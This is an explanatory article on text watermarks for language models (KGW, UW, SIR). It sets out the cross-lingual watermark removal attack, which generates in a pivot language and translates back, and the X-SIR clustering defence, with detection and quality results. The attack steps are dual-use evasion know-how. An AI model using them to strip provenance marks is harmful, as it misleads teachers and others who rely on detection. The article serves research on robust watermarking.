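# Text watermarks and translation: the cross-lingual watermark removal attack (CWRA) and the X-SIR defence

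## How text watermarks worked before 2024, and which changes they were tested against

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's output that is too faint for a reader to notice but easy to detect with a program that has the rule behind it. The provider builds this rule into the way the model picks words. A teacher can later run a detector on an essay to check where it came from, or an AI company can run one on web pages it might use as training data. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that Google DeepMind puts a watermark called SynthID into the output of all its Gemini text models.

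A text watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices, so translation can remove it by replacing the words. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used this weakness in the cross-lingual watermark removal attack (CWRA), in which a user gets the model's answer in one language and then translates it into the language they wanted. They tested the attack on three watermarks from 2023, KGW, UW and SIR. They also proposed a partial defence, X-SIR, which gives words with the same meaning in different languages the same mark.

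### The green list

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more. To continue a text, the model gives every token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. At most points in a text, several tokens would work about equally well, and a watermark uses this freedom to influence which one is chosen.

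KGW takes its name from the first three authors of the paper that introduced it, and most later designs start from it. As Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, each new token takes four steps:

1. A hash function turns the preceding token, or in some versions several preceding tokens, into a number. The same input always gives the same number, and a slightly different input gives an unrelated one.
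2. The number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list holding the rest.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
4. Softmax and the random draw then proceed as usual.

With δ = 2, the odds of any green token against any red one rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. This has a large effect when the model has many plausible continuations, but after "Barack" it will write "Obama" whatever the token's colour. Text with few plausible continuations, such as computer code or a passage the model has memorised, therefore carries a weak watermark.

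Detection requires neither the model nor the prompt. Anyone with the hash function, and the secret key if the provider uses one, can rebuild the green list for each position and count how many tokens fall on it. The watermark strength is

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

where n is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on each green list. An unwatermarked text contains γn green tokens on average. The denominator is the standard deviation around that average, so z measures how many standard deviations the text lies above chance.

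In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, an average of 50 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 53, z is about 0.5, which is common in human-written text. If it finds 90, z is about 6.5, which is too high to plausibly be a coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest calling a text watermarked when z exceeds 4, which takes 75 green tokens in this example. About 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts would exceed that threshold. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, it caught 99.4% of the watermarked texts of about 200 tokens that they generated with the small open model OPT-1.3B, but only 72.9% with δ = 1.

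### Why one changed word counts more than once

If an editor replaces one word, the new word may be red where the old one was green. The old word also determined the green list for the next position, so the unedited token there is checked against a new list and may turn red too. A longer hash window means that each edit affects more tokens. If each hash uses five tokens, one substitution changes the lists for the next five positions and, with half the vocabulary green, removes about 2.5 green tokens on average.

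Short windows make the watermark harder to keep secret. An outsider who collects enough output can count which tokens follow a given token unusually often, and so reconstruct its green list. Longer windows make this impractical because there are far more token combinations to count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose a window of two or three tokens as a compromise for the basic scheme.

KGW can withstand a lot of editing. "A Watermark for Large Language Models" gives the example of a 1,000-token text, all green, with γ = 0.5, and an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens as damagingly as possible. Each change turns two tokens red, which leaves 600 green tokens where chance would give 500, and z is still about 6.3. This result depends on most tokens staying in place, and translation into another language keeps almost none of them.

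### UW and SIR

KGW slightly shifts the model's word frequencies. The unbiased watermark (UW) of Hu and colleagues (2023) avoids this because each token's probability, averaged over the random seeds, is exactly what it would be without a watermark. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes how UW works. A hash seeds a shuffle of the vocabulary, then the program discards the tokens that make up the first half of the total probability and doubles the probabilities of the rest. The detector adds up the reweighted probabilities of the tokens it finds in the text.

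*A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents SIR, which addresses the dilemma over window length. SIR bases the green list on the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens. Rewording a sentence should then leave the later lists mostly unchanged, while an outsider trying to work out the lists should face as many different ones as there are topics.

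SIR represents the meaning of all the text so far using an embedding model, a language model that turns a passage into a vector of numbers, with similar vectors for passages of similar meaning. A small trained network takes this vector and returns a bias Δ for every token in the vocabulary. SIR multiplies these biases by a strength δ and adds them to the logits.

Liu and colleagues train the network towards two goals. The first is that the more similar two passages' embeddings are, the more similar their biases should be. Even unrelated passages tend to have somewhat similar embeddings (the average similarity was 0.45 with their embedding model), which would make the biases barely change from topic to topic, so the training procedure stretches the similarities to run from −1 to 1. The second goal is that positive and negative biases should cancel out, both within each passage and for each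 token across many passages, and that all biases should be about the same size. A final squashing function pushes nearly every bias to +1 or −1, which again divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half.

The watermark strength is the mean bias over the tokens of the text. It is near 0 for ordinary writing and would be 1 if every token were green. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a news item about a false missile alert in Hawaii scored 0.77, then 0.41 after GPT-3.5 rewrote it. Because almost all the biases are +1 or −1, the share of green tokens fell from nearly 90% to about 70%, which is still well above chance for a text that long. SIR gives up some rigour for this robustness to rewriting. KGW's false alarm rate follows from the random draw of the lists, whereas SIR relies on its training to keep ordinary text near 0, and Liu and colleagues say they can't guarantee this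 for text unlike their training data.

The original version of SIR uses an embedding model that handles only English, as He and colleagues point out. SIR also sets each token's bias from the meaning of the context, regardless of what the token itself means. Its network has 1,000 outputs, and a random table assigns each token in the vocabulary to one of them. "Dog" and its German counterpart "Hund" can therefore get opposite biases in identical contexts, a problem that X-SIR addresses with semantic clusters.

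### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each text a score, and texts that score above a chosen threshold are classed as watermarked. A common measure that doesn't require a threshold is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The alternative is to set the threshold so that a fixed share of unwatermarked texts, such as 1%, is wrongly flagged, and then report the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches. This is the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate.

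If the detector's output can lead to an accusation, the false positive rate has to be very low. A university that checks 10,000 honestly written essays would accuse about 1,000 innocent students at a false positive rate of 10%, and about 100 at 1%. At KGW's threshold of z = 4, it would expect to accuse none, or at most one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues worry about non-native speakers and people who write with software aids, because detectors that look for machine-like style can wrongly flag their prose. A watermark test does not depend on style in that way, but it protects these writers only if the threshold is strict.

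A detector can have a good AUC and still be useless at low false positive rates. *DenMark* (2026) reports results for a green-list watermark on diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. On text translated sentence by sentence into another language and back, the watermark reached an AUC of 0.965, but at a false positive rate of 0.5% it caught 61% of the texts. Papers also use different rates. Liu and colleagues report the true positive rate at false positive rates of 1% and 10%, while He and colleagues report it only at 10%, which is far too lenient for accusing anyone.

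### Robustness tests before 2024

The first KGW paper tested a modest attack in which a small language model, T5, replaced individual words. Replacing 10% of them lowered the AUC by 0.01. Replacing 30% substantially weakened the watermark but also made the text much less fluent.

Later in 2023, the same group (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues) tested stronger changes in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a paraphrasing model, rewrite whole watermarked texts. The AUC stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600. When they pasted 150 watermarked tokens into a 600-token passage by a human writer, the AUC was above 0.95. Volunteers who rewrote texts by hand to remove the watermark weakened it more than the models did, but about 800 tokens were usually enough to detect it even at a false positive rate of 1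 in 100,000.

Their explanation is that paraphrases reuse fragments of the original, and each surviving fragment tends to contain more green tokens than chance would produce. If tokens are green a fraction ε more often than chance, the detector needs about z²(1 − γ)/(ε²γ) tokens to reach a given z. For z = 4 and γ = 0.25, an excess of 50% takes 192 tokens and an excess of 10% takes 4,800. On this view, an attack that leaves some excess only raises the amount of text needed, but if ε = 0, no amount is enough.

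Liu and colleagues put SIR through GPT-3.5 and Dipper rewriting, synonym swaps, copy-paste, and a trick in which the model inserts a symbol after every token and the user deletes them afterwards. Their results for rewriting by GPT-3.5 show how much the hash window matters, and how much the false positive rate does:

| Watermark | TPR at 1% false positives, untouched | TPR at 1%, rewritten | TPR at 10%, rewritten |
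|---|---|---|---|
| KGW with one fixed green list | 96.0% | 59.0% | 88.5% |
| KGW, short window | 100% | 53.5% | 76.0% |
| KGW, longer window | 100% | 22.5% | 49.0% |
| SIR | 100% | 74.0% | 86.5% |

These figures are for random sampling from LLaMA-7B. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the best, the fixed list beat SIR at both rates. A fixed list is also the easiest to crack, because its green words turn up too often.

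Zhiwei He and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that existing watermarks had been tested "solely within monolingual contexts". That is fair if it means that the text reached the detector in its original language. Researchers had already tried translating text into another language and back as a way to paraphrase it. *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (2023) did this to a growing share of sentences and found that the watermark weakened steadily, although polishing by GPT-3.5 altered the text more than round-trip translation did.

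*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) tested watermarks by translating English texts into French or Russian and back. The round trip through French often left large chunks of the original intact. After the round trip through Russian, only the paper's own EXP-edit watermark remained reliably detectable at the 5% significance level. Its detector aligns the text with a secret random sequence and tolerates insertions and deletions. KGW's detection stagnated or even got worse as the texts grew longer, which casts doubt on the idea that more text always restores detection. On answers from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, however, KGW outperformed EXP-edit after both round trips. Kuditipudi and colleagues checked only a few of the translations for meaning, so bad translation may explain some of the loss in detection.

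*Mark My Words* (2023) compared several watermarks and ranked paraphrasing and translation as the most effective of the changes it tested for defeating them. Yet translating the text into Russian and back defeated the two best watermarks less than 20% of the time at all but one setting of the model's randomness, compared with at least 60% for paraphrasing by GPT-3.5.

Translating a text once and leaving it in the new language is a different operation, which none of these tests measured. The first KGW paper's list of attacks doesn't mention translation. The closest it comes is prompts that make the model write in a reversible code, for example with every letter a replaced by e. Search Engine Journal quotes Aaronson, who designed a watermark for OpenAI in 2022, as conceding in a lecture that November (posted as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*) that such watermarks "can all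 be defeated with enough effort", with paraphrasing by another AI as his example. He later discussed watermarking on podcasts, including an April episode with Filan (2023). According to one listener's summary of a podcast interview from his time at OpenAI, he had not yet solved the problem of users asking for output in one language and then translating it into another.

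## 2024: how much of a watermark translation removes

"Can Watermarks Survive Translation?", by He and colleagues, first appeared online in February 2024, and a revised version followed that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper reports two experiments on KGW, UW and SIR. The first translated watermarked English texts into four other languages and measured how much of the watermark remained. The second tested CWRA, which gives the user a text in the language they started from.

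### Cross-lingual consistency

He and colleagues call a watermark's ability to keep its strength through translation its cross-lingual consistency, and they measure it in two ways. If S is the watermark strength of a text before translation and Ŝ is its strength afterwards, the first measure is the Pearson correlation

r = cov(S, Ŝ) / (σ_S σ_Ŝ)

where cov is the covariance of the two scores across many texts and the σs are their standard deviations. The correlation is close to 1 if the texts with the strongest watermarks before translation also have the strongest ones afterwards, and close to 0 if the two scores have no linear relationship. The second measure is the relative error

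RE = average of |Ŝ − S| / |S|, × 100%

A text whose score falls from 8 to 2 has a relative error of 75%. The error is 100% if the score falls to 0 and can exceed 100% if it falls below 0.

Either measure can mislead by itself. If translation cut every score to a tenth, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though the watermark had nearly gone. The correlation could also be low even if most of the watermark survived, because texts of equal length carry watermarks of fairly similar strength and the differences between them are partly chance. A low correlation together with a high relative error is much better evidence of loss.

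For the first experiment, He and colleagues took 500 English prompts from mC4, a large collection of web text. Two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Baichuan-7B and Llama-2-7B, continued every prompt for 200 tokens. Baichuan's developers built it for Chinese and English, while Llama-2 officially supports only English. KGW used a green list of a quarter of the vocabulary, a δ of 2 and a hash of the preceding four tokens. UW used a hash of the preceding five, in a variant where the hash picks the next token outright. For SIR, they replaced the English-only embedding model with a multilingual one. GPT-3.5 then translated the texts into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The averages over the four languages were:

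| Model | Watermark | Correlation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-7B | KGW | 0.05 | 93% |
| Baichuan-7B | UW | 0.14 | 98% |
| Baichuan-7B | SIR | 0.28 | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B | KGW | 0.10 | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B | UW | 0.19 | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B | SIR | 0.21 | 84% |

On their conference poster, He and colleagues wrote that watermark strength "drops to almost zero" after translation. Longer texts do little to offset a loss this large. A KGW text that loses 90% of its score would have to be 100 times as long to regain it, or 20,000 tokens instead of 200. Even this assumes that the remaining 10% comes from the watermark and not from noise.

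KGW fails because its detector rebuilds the green lists by hashing the tokens it receives, which after translation are Chinese or French. These lists are unrelated to the ones used to generate the original text, so about a quarter of the tokens are green, as in unwatermarked text.

SIR kept slightly more of its strength, which He and colleagues attribute to SIR's dependence on meaning. With a multilingual embedding model, an English passage and its French translation should produce similar green lists. But a word and its translation can still have opposite biases, as with "dog" and the German "Hund".

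### Similar languages and distant ones

The published results don't show that any of the three watermarks survives translation into French or German better than translation into Chinese or Japanese, even though French and German share many words with English. On Llama-2-7B, SIR's correlation was lower for German (0.14) than for Chinese (0.27), although Llama-2's vocabulary includes tokens for European languages.

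The first version of the paper had a different result. In it, He and colleagues used a chat version of Llama-2 and 1,000 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. SIR's correlations were −0.11 for Chinese and −0.16 for Japanese, but 0.15 for French and 0.32 for German, and they concluded that SIR did better between similar languages on that model. The pattern disappeared when they changed the prompts and the model. The correlations are too unstable to rank languages by, though the relative errors were high in both versions.

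The relative error is also a poor guide to whether a detector will catch a translated text. For SIR on Baichuan-7B, the relative error was lower for Chinese (75%) than for Japanese (95%). But when He and colleagues measured detection on the same kind of translations, the Chinese ones were harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.61 compared with 0.73 for Japanese. The relative error compares a translation with its own original, whereas a detector has to distinguish the translation from texts that never had a watermark.

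The code for the experiments, which Zhiwei He posted on GitHub (zwhe99, 2024, *X-SIR*), uses English passages by human writers as the unwatermarked texts. A Chinese translation may therefore score higher or lower merely because it is in Chinese. On a third model, Mistral-7B, SIR's AUC after direct translation was below 0.5 for three of the four languages, so translations in those three usually scored lower than the human-written English. Losing the watermark can't explain that, because a text with no watermark should score about the same as the comparison texts. A detector for translated text would need comparison texts in the same language.

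### The attack

Direct translation is of limited use for hiding where a text came from, because the result is in a different language. A student who has to hand in an English essay can't submit a Chinese one. Re-translation turns the text back into English, but it removes less of the watermark than CWRA does.

In CWRA, the model receives the question and answers it in a pivot language, and a translator then turns the answer into the user's language. Suppose the pivot is Chinese and the user wants English. The watermark consists of the model's choices among Chinese tokens, and almost none of those tokens appear in the English text. The translator chooses the English words without using the green lists, so they are green about as often as words in unwatermarked English text.

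Re-translation starts with watermarked English text. A translator that turns it into Chinese and back will often arrive at the same English phrases, because there are only so many natural ways to say the same thing. Paraphrases also repeat phrases from the original, which is how Kirchenbauer and colleagues explained why KGW often survives them. With CWRA, there is no earlier English version whose phrases could return. Names, numbers and quotations in Latin script may pass through unchanged, but they make up a small part of most texts.

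He and colleagues give this loss of repeated phrases as one of two reasons why CWRA does more damage than rewriting. The other is that nobody had designed these watermarks to work across languages. Re-translation puts the watermarked text through two translations and CWRA through only one, so the number of translations does not explain the greater damage.

The defences that protect KGW against other attacks don't help against CWRA. A secret key and a long hash window protect the green lists, but an attacker can use CWRA without knowing them. Changing the detection threshold doesn't restore a signal that is missing from the text. The final text could still carry a watermark if the translator were a watermarked model, but that watermark would identify the translator.

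### Detection after the attack

For the second experiment, He and colleagues used Baichuan-7B with English as the user's language and Chinese as the pivot. They took 500 items from Multi-News, a news summarisation dataset, and 500 from ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations. The expected outputs averaged 198 tokens, about as long as the texts in the first experiment. GPT-3.5 did all the translating and paraphrasing, so differences between the attacks don't come from using different models.

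This table gives the share of watermarked texts that each detector caught at a 10% false positive rate, for both tasks combined, and the AUC under CWRA:

| Watermark | No attack | Re-translation | Paraphrase | CWRA | AUC under CWRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.2% | 77.6% | 59.4% | 21.3% | 0.61 |
| UW | 91.3% | 26.3% | 23.8% | 16.6% | 0.54 |
| SIR | 94.0% | 82.5% | 68.2% | 23.0% | 0.67 |

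At a 10% false positive rate, a detector that guessed at random would catch 10% of watermarked texts. Without an attack, KGW's detector is about ten times as likely to flag a watermarked text as an unwatermarked one. After CWRA it is only about twice as likely, which is too weak to justify an accusation. An accusation would require a false positive rate of 1% or lower, and at that rate the detector would catch even fewer watermarked texts.

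How much more CWRA removes than the older attacks depends on the watermark. Re-translation and paraphrasing already removed most of UW's detectability, and CWRA lowered it only a little further. KGW and SIR survived both older attacks reasonably well, so CWRA was a new problem for them. Paraphrasing damaged all three watermarks more than re-translation did, as "Mark My Words" had also found.

In the published abstract, He and colleagues write that CWRA reduces AUCs to "a random-guessing level". That description is fair for UW (0.54), slightly overstates the drop for KGW (0.61), and doesn't fit SIR (0.67). SIR's AUC also differed by task, at 0.60 for summaries and 0.76 for answers to questions. With a separate threshold for each task, the detector caught 22% of the summaries and 46% of the answers, and 46% is far from guessing. He and colleagues were more exact in the first version's abstract,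 where they reported a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.67.

### Text quality

The first experiment did not test whether translation ruined the text, which would make the attack a minor threat. In a July 2024 talk, Zhiwei He and colleagues explained that they had not evaluated quality because the translations were in a different language from the originals. CWRA returns English text, so they could compare its quality with that of the model's direct English output. They concluded that the attack removes the watermark "without performance loss".

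The evidence is a set of ROUGE scores. ROUGE measures how much wording a text shares with a reference text, such as a summary by a human writer. ROUGE-1 counts single words in common, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Scores run from 0 to 100. These are the ROUGE-1 scores that He and colleagues obtained:

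| Task and attack | KGW | UW | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, no attack | 14.24 | 13.65 | 13.34 |
| Summaries, paraphrase | 15.10 | 14.72 | 15.56 |
| Summaries, CWRA | 18.98 | 15.88 | 17.38 |
| Questions, no attack | 19.00 | 11.70 | 16.95 |
| Questions, paraphrase | 18.45 | 14.38 | 17.17 |
| Questions, CWRA | 18.23 | 15.20 | 17.47 |

CWRA raised five of these six scores and every ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L score, so it improved the text by this measure. It lowered only KGW's score on questions.

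Translation alone is unlikely to improve a summary. He and colleagues suspect that the gain arises because Baichuan-7B is better in Chinese than in English. If so, part of the improvement comes from prompting the model in its stronger language, and a pivot language that the model handles badly could lower the quality instead, though they didn't test one.

GPT-3.5 probably accounts for another part of the increase in scores. It was a stronger model than Baichuan-7B, and it wrote the final English text in every attack. Paraphrasing the English output with GPT-3.5, without translation, also raised five of the six scores. On the SIR summaries, paraphrasing added 2.2 points and CWRA added 4.0.

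ROUGE is also a crude measure of answer quality. Two good answers to the same question can have few words in common, and a fluent translation that gets a name or a date wrong can score almost as high as a correct one. Before any attack, the scores on questions ranged from 11.70 for UW to 19.00 for KGW, a wider gap than any change that CWRA produced. UW's low score probably doesn't mean its answers were worse, because UW should on average leave the model's word choices as they would be without a watermark. He and colleagues used no human raters. Their results make a large loss of quality unlikely for this model and this pair of languages, but they don't show that the translated answers were as accurate as the originals.

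### One model and one pivot

The detection results are similarly limited, because He and colleagues tested CWRA on one model, with one pivot language and one translator. The languages covered were English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, which all have plenty of online text. *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* criticises later work on multilingual watermarks for the same narrow choice of languages. That choice may matter more for some watermarks than for others. In *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025), detection after translation was similar across languages for KGW but varied more for Unigram, a watermark with a single fixed green list.

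Baichuan-7B and Llama-2-7B are small models from 2023, far weaker than the ones people use now. This affects the findings on quality more than those on detection. A better model may write better answers in the pivot language, and a better translator may introduce fewer errors, so the attack probably lowers the quality of the text less now. Whatever the size of the model, if the watermark is in the choice of Chinese words, translating the text into English removes almost all of the signal that a KGW detector measures.

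## 2024: how X-SIR gives translated words the same mark

CWRA works because the watermarks of 2023 mark particular words, and translation replaces those words while keeping their meaning. X-SIR, the defence He and colleagues proposed in the same paper, gives words with the same meaning the same mark. If "dog" is green at some point in an English text, "Hund" should be green at the matching point in the German translation.

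### Two conditions

Let G(x) be the green list that follows a context x, and let x′ and v′ be the translations of the context x and the token v. The watermark survives at this position if v′ is in G(x′) whenever v is in G(x). He and colleagues split this requirement into two conditions:

1. Tokens with the same meaning are on the same list, so if v is in G(x), v′ is too.
2. Contexts with the same meaning produce the same lists, so G(x) = G(x′).

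If v is green, the first condition puts v′ in G(x), and the second makes G(x) the same list as G(x′).

He and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny languages. The first consists of the hollow symbols □, ☆ and ♡, the second of the solid symbols ■, ★ and ♥, and symbols of the same shape have the same meaning. After □, a watermarked model that knows both languages chooses among the stars and hearts. It picks ☆, which is green. A translator then turns "□ ☆" into "■ ★". The detector sees only the translation, so it works out the lists that follow ■ and looks up ★. These lists show what can happen:

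| Case | Green after □ | Green after ■ | Colour of ★ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | ☆ ★ | ☆ ★ | Green |
| Only the second holds | ☆ ♥ | ☆ ♥ | Red |
| Only the first holds | ☆ ★ | ♡ ♥ | Red |

With a real vocabulary, a translated token can still be green by chance when a condition fails, but no more often than a token in unwatermarked text.

KGW meets neither condition. SIR comes close to meeting the second when it has a multilingual embedding model. Nearly all of SIR's biases are +1 or −1, so if two contexts have biases with a cosine similarity of s, a share (1 + s)/2 of the vocabulary has the same colour in both. At a similarity of 0.8, 90% of the vocabulary would have the same colour. SIR does not meet the first condition, because it assigns tokens to the outputs of its network at random.

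### Building the clusters

X-SIR meets the first condition by giving one bias to a whole group of tokens. It builds these semantic clusters before the model writes anything, using the model's vocabulary and a bilingual dictionary:

1. Every token in the vocabulary becomes a node in a graph.
2. For each dictionary entry, the program checks whether both words are tokens in the vocabulary. If they are, it draws an edge between them.
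3. Each connected component of the graph becomes a cluster. Two tokens are in the same component if a path of edges leads from one to the other.

The third step links words even if no dictionary entry pairs them directly. With the entries dog–chien and dog–Hund, French "chien" and German "Hund" end up in the same cluster because both are paired with "dog". A token without any edges forms a cluster of its own.

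Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, put a special symbol at the start of a word. A vocabulary can therefore contain "dog" both with and without the symbol, but a dictionary has only the plain word. He and colleagues say in their talk that their clustering takes this symbol into account.

When the model generates text, X-SIR changes the logit z of each token i to

z̃ᵢ = zᵢ + Δ_C(i)

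where C(i) is the cluster that contains token i and Δ_C(i) is that cluster's bias in the current context. If tokens i and j are translations of each other, C(i) = C(j), and both get the same bias. The strength δ and the detector work as in SIR, except that the detector looks up each token's cluster first.

X-SIR is a small change to SIR. In the code Zhiwei He posted as zwhe99, the commands for the two methods load the same embedding model and trained network. They differ only in the file that maps tokens to the network's outputs.

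### From generation to detection

The following words and numbers are an invented illustration. Suppose the dictionary produces these four clusters:

- dog, chien, Hund
- drinks, boit, trinkt
- water, eau, Wasser
- milk, lait, Milch

The model has written "The dog drinks" and gives "water" and "milk" the same logit, 2. X-SIR passes the three words to the embedding model, and the network returns a bias of +1 for the water cluster and −1 for the milk cluster. With δ = 1, the logits become 3 and 1, so "water" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "milk". The model picks "water". Suppose "dog" and "drinks" were green as well.

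A user translates the sentence into German as "Der Hund trinkt Wasser", and the detector scores it word by word:

| German context | Next word | Cluster | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der | Hund | dog, chien, Hund | +1 |
| Der Hund | trinkt | drinks, boit, trinkt | +1 |
| Der Hund trinkt | Wasser | water, eau, Wasser | +1 |

The mean bias is 1, the same as in English. With SIR, each German word's bias would be unrelated to that of its English counterpart, and the expected mean would be about 0.

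The French sentence "Le chien boit de l'eau" matches the English less closely because "de" and "l'" have no counterparts in it. If these two tokens are green or red at random and the other three after "Le" stay green, the expected mean is 3/5, or 0.6. A detector would need far more than five tokens to conclude anything, but unmatched tokens also dilute the watermark in long texts.

If all other tokens are random, a translation keeps roughly q × s of the original watermark score, where q is the share of its tokens that belong to the same cluster as the word they translate, and s is the similarity between the biases before and after translation. With q = 0.5 and s = 0.8, it keeps 40%. A better embedding model can raise s, but the translation will still keep little of the score if the dictionary covers few of the tokens.

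CWRA follows the same process with the languages in a different order. The model might write in French, and the detector would then look up the translated English words in the clusters of their French counterparts.

### Words with several meanings

A dictionary entry links two words without specifying which sense it applies to. In a hypothetical example, not taken from He and colleagues, the German "Bank" means both a financial bank and a bench, so the entries Bank–bank and Bank–bench put "bank" and "bench" in one cluster. French entries add "banque" and "banc". The English "bank" can also mean the side of a river, which adds the German "Ufer", and "Ufer" adds "shore". Shared spelling can also create links. If French "chat" (cat) and English "chat" share a token, words for cats and words for conversation end up in the same cluster.

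The watermark can still survive translation despite this, because "bench" and "banc" have the same colour. But it can no longer favour "bench" over "bank" in any context. Large clusters could also make the scores of ordinary texts more erratic. SIR's biases change little while the topic stays the same, so a passage that uses many words from one large cluster gets many equal biases, and its score can move away from 0 by chance. The published algorithm has no step for splitting such clusters.

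### Detection after translation

He and colleagues built X-SIR with a dictionary covering English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. They repeated their earlier tests on Baichuan-7B and reported an average gain over SIR of 0.221 in AUC and 0.448 in the true positive rate at 10% false positives. The averages come from four tests:

| Test | AUC, SIR | AUC, X-SIR | TPR, SIR | TPR, X-SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
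| Direct translation into Chinese | 0.614 | 0.905 | 16.4% | 70.2% |
| Direct translation into Japanese | 0.733 | 0.911 | 21.6% | 69.6% |
| CWRA, summaries | 0.604 | 0.868 | 22.3% | 64.0% |
| CWRA, questions | 0.764 | 0.915 | 46.2% | 82.0% |

These averages exclude French and German, for which X-SIR improved detection less. It raised the true positive rate from 29.4% to 35.4% after translation into French and from 11.2% to 31.8% after translation into German. For direct translation, the average gain is 51 percentage points for Chinese and Japanese but 32 for all four languages.

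The first version of the paper reported that X-SIR raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.88 for the two CWRA tasks combined. X-SIR also lowered the relative error between scores before and after the attack, from 66% to 43% for summaries and from 71% to 35% for questions, but a substantial part of the watermark still disappeared.

Detection is much weaker at a stricter threshold. In the results that zwhe99 published with the code, X-SIR detected 86.2% of the untouched English texts on Baichuan-7B at a 1% false positive rate, but only 18.2% after translation into Chinese, 11.2% for Japanese, 6.0% for German and 4.6% for French. The comparison texts were again in English, which may have affected the rates for translations.

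### Results on four models

An appendix to the published paper repeats the direct translation test on three more models. Each cell gives the true positive rate at 10% false positives, first for SIR and then for X-SIR:

| Model | Chinese | Japanese | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-7B | 16% → 70% | 22% → 70% | 29% → 35% | 11% → 32% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 13% → 79% | 24% → 13% | 10% → 40% | 20% → 38% |
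| Llama-2-7B | 9% → 13% | 8% → 15% | 17% → 83% | 30% → 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% → 25% | 7% → 11% | 9% → 63% | 15% → 53% |

X-SIR did better than SIR in 15 of the 16 cases, all except Japanese on Baichuan2-7B. The size of the gain depended heavily on the model and language. On Llama-2-7B, X-SIR detected most of the French translations but was barely better than guessing for Chinese. On Baichuan-7B, it did far better for Chinese than for French.

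The models' vocabularies are the likely reason. Llama's tokenizer tends to split a Chinese character into several bytes, as He and colleagues noted in their talk, and a dictionary has no entries for bytes. These results support the clustering idea better than the averages on Baichuan-7B do, because the gains are largest where the vocabulary is likely to contain many whole words that a dictionary can link.

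### Untouched and paraphrased text

He and colleagues found little sign that clustering weakens the watermark in untranslated texts. At a 10% false positive rate, X-SIR detected between 97.6% and 99.4% of unmodified texts on the four models, and SIR detected between 98.0% and 98.8%. After paraphrasing, X-SIR detected more than SIR on all four, by 13 percentage points on Baichuan-7B and by 1 to 3 points on the others. They explain this by treating a paraphrase as a translation within one language. For example, "big" and "large" can share a cluster because both translate to the German "groß", so swapping one for the other leaves the colour unchanged.

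A second set of tests was less favourable to X-SIR. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) included it among the nine algorithms in *MarkLLM*, an open-source toolkit for generating, detecting and comparing watermarks. Zhiwei He is a co-author of that paper, so the tests were not independent. Pan and colleagues generated 200 English texts per algorithm with Llama-7B. At a 1% false positive rate, X-SIR caught 94.0% of them, compared with 99.0% for SIR. With each detector at its own best threshold, X-SIR also caught fewer paraphrased texts, with 87.5% against SIR's 89.1% after rewriting by GPT-3.5 and 83.5% against 89.4% after rewriting by Dipper. The GPT-3.5 gap is about three texts out of 200. Large clusters might explain the lower detection rate on unparaphrased text, but Pan and colleagues did not test this.

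The clusters seem to have little effect on text quality. He and colleagues compared the two watermarks on the summaries and answers from their CWRA experiment, without any attack:

| Task | Watermark | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | SIR | 13.34 | 1.79 | 12.43 |
| Summaries | X-SIR | 15.65 | 2.04 | 14.29 |
| Questions | SIR | 16.95 | 1.35 | 14.91 |
| Questions | X-SIR | 16.77 | 1.39 | 14.07 |

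X-SIR scored higher than SIR on summaries and about the same on questions. The two were also close in tests by Pan and colleagues, where models solved 37% of a set of programming problems with SIR, 36% with X-SIR and 43% without a watermark. Both watermarks therefore lowered performance, but X-SIR's clustering lowered it only slightly more.

### Limits that He and colleagues state

On Baichuan-7B, X-SIR raised the correlation between watermark scores before and after translation for all four languages compared with SIR. It also reduced the relative error, which measures how much strength the watermark loses in translation, for Chinese and Japanese but not for French or German. He and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's vocabulary, which supports Chinese and Japanese better.

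The method covers only languages that the model supports, while an attacker can choose any pivot language. Judging by the table, Chinese would be a better pivot than French for removing the watermark on Llama-2-7B, but the attacker may get lower-quality text if the model writes worse in Chinese.

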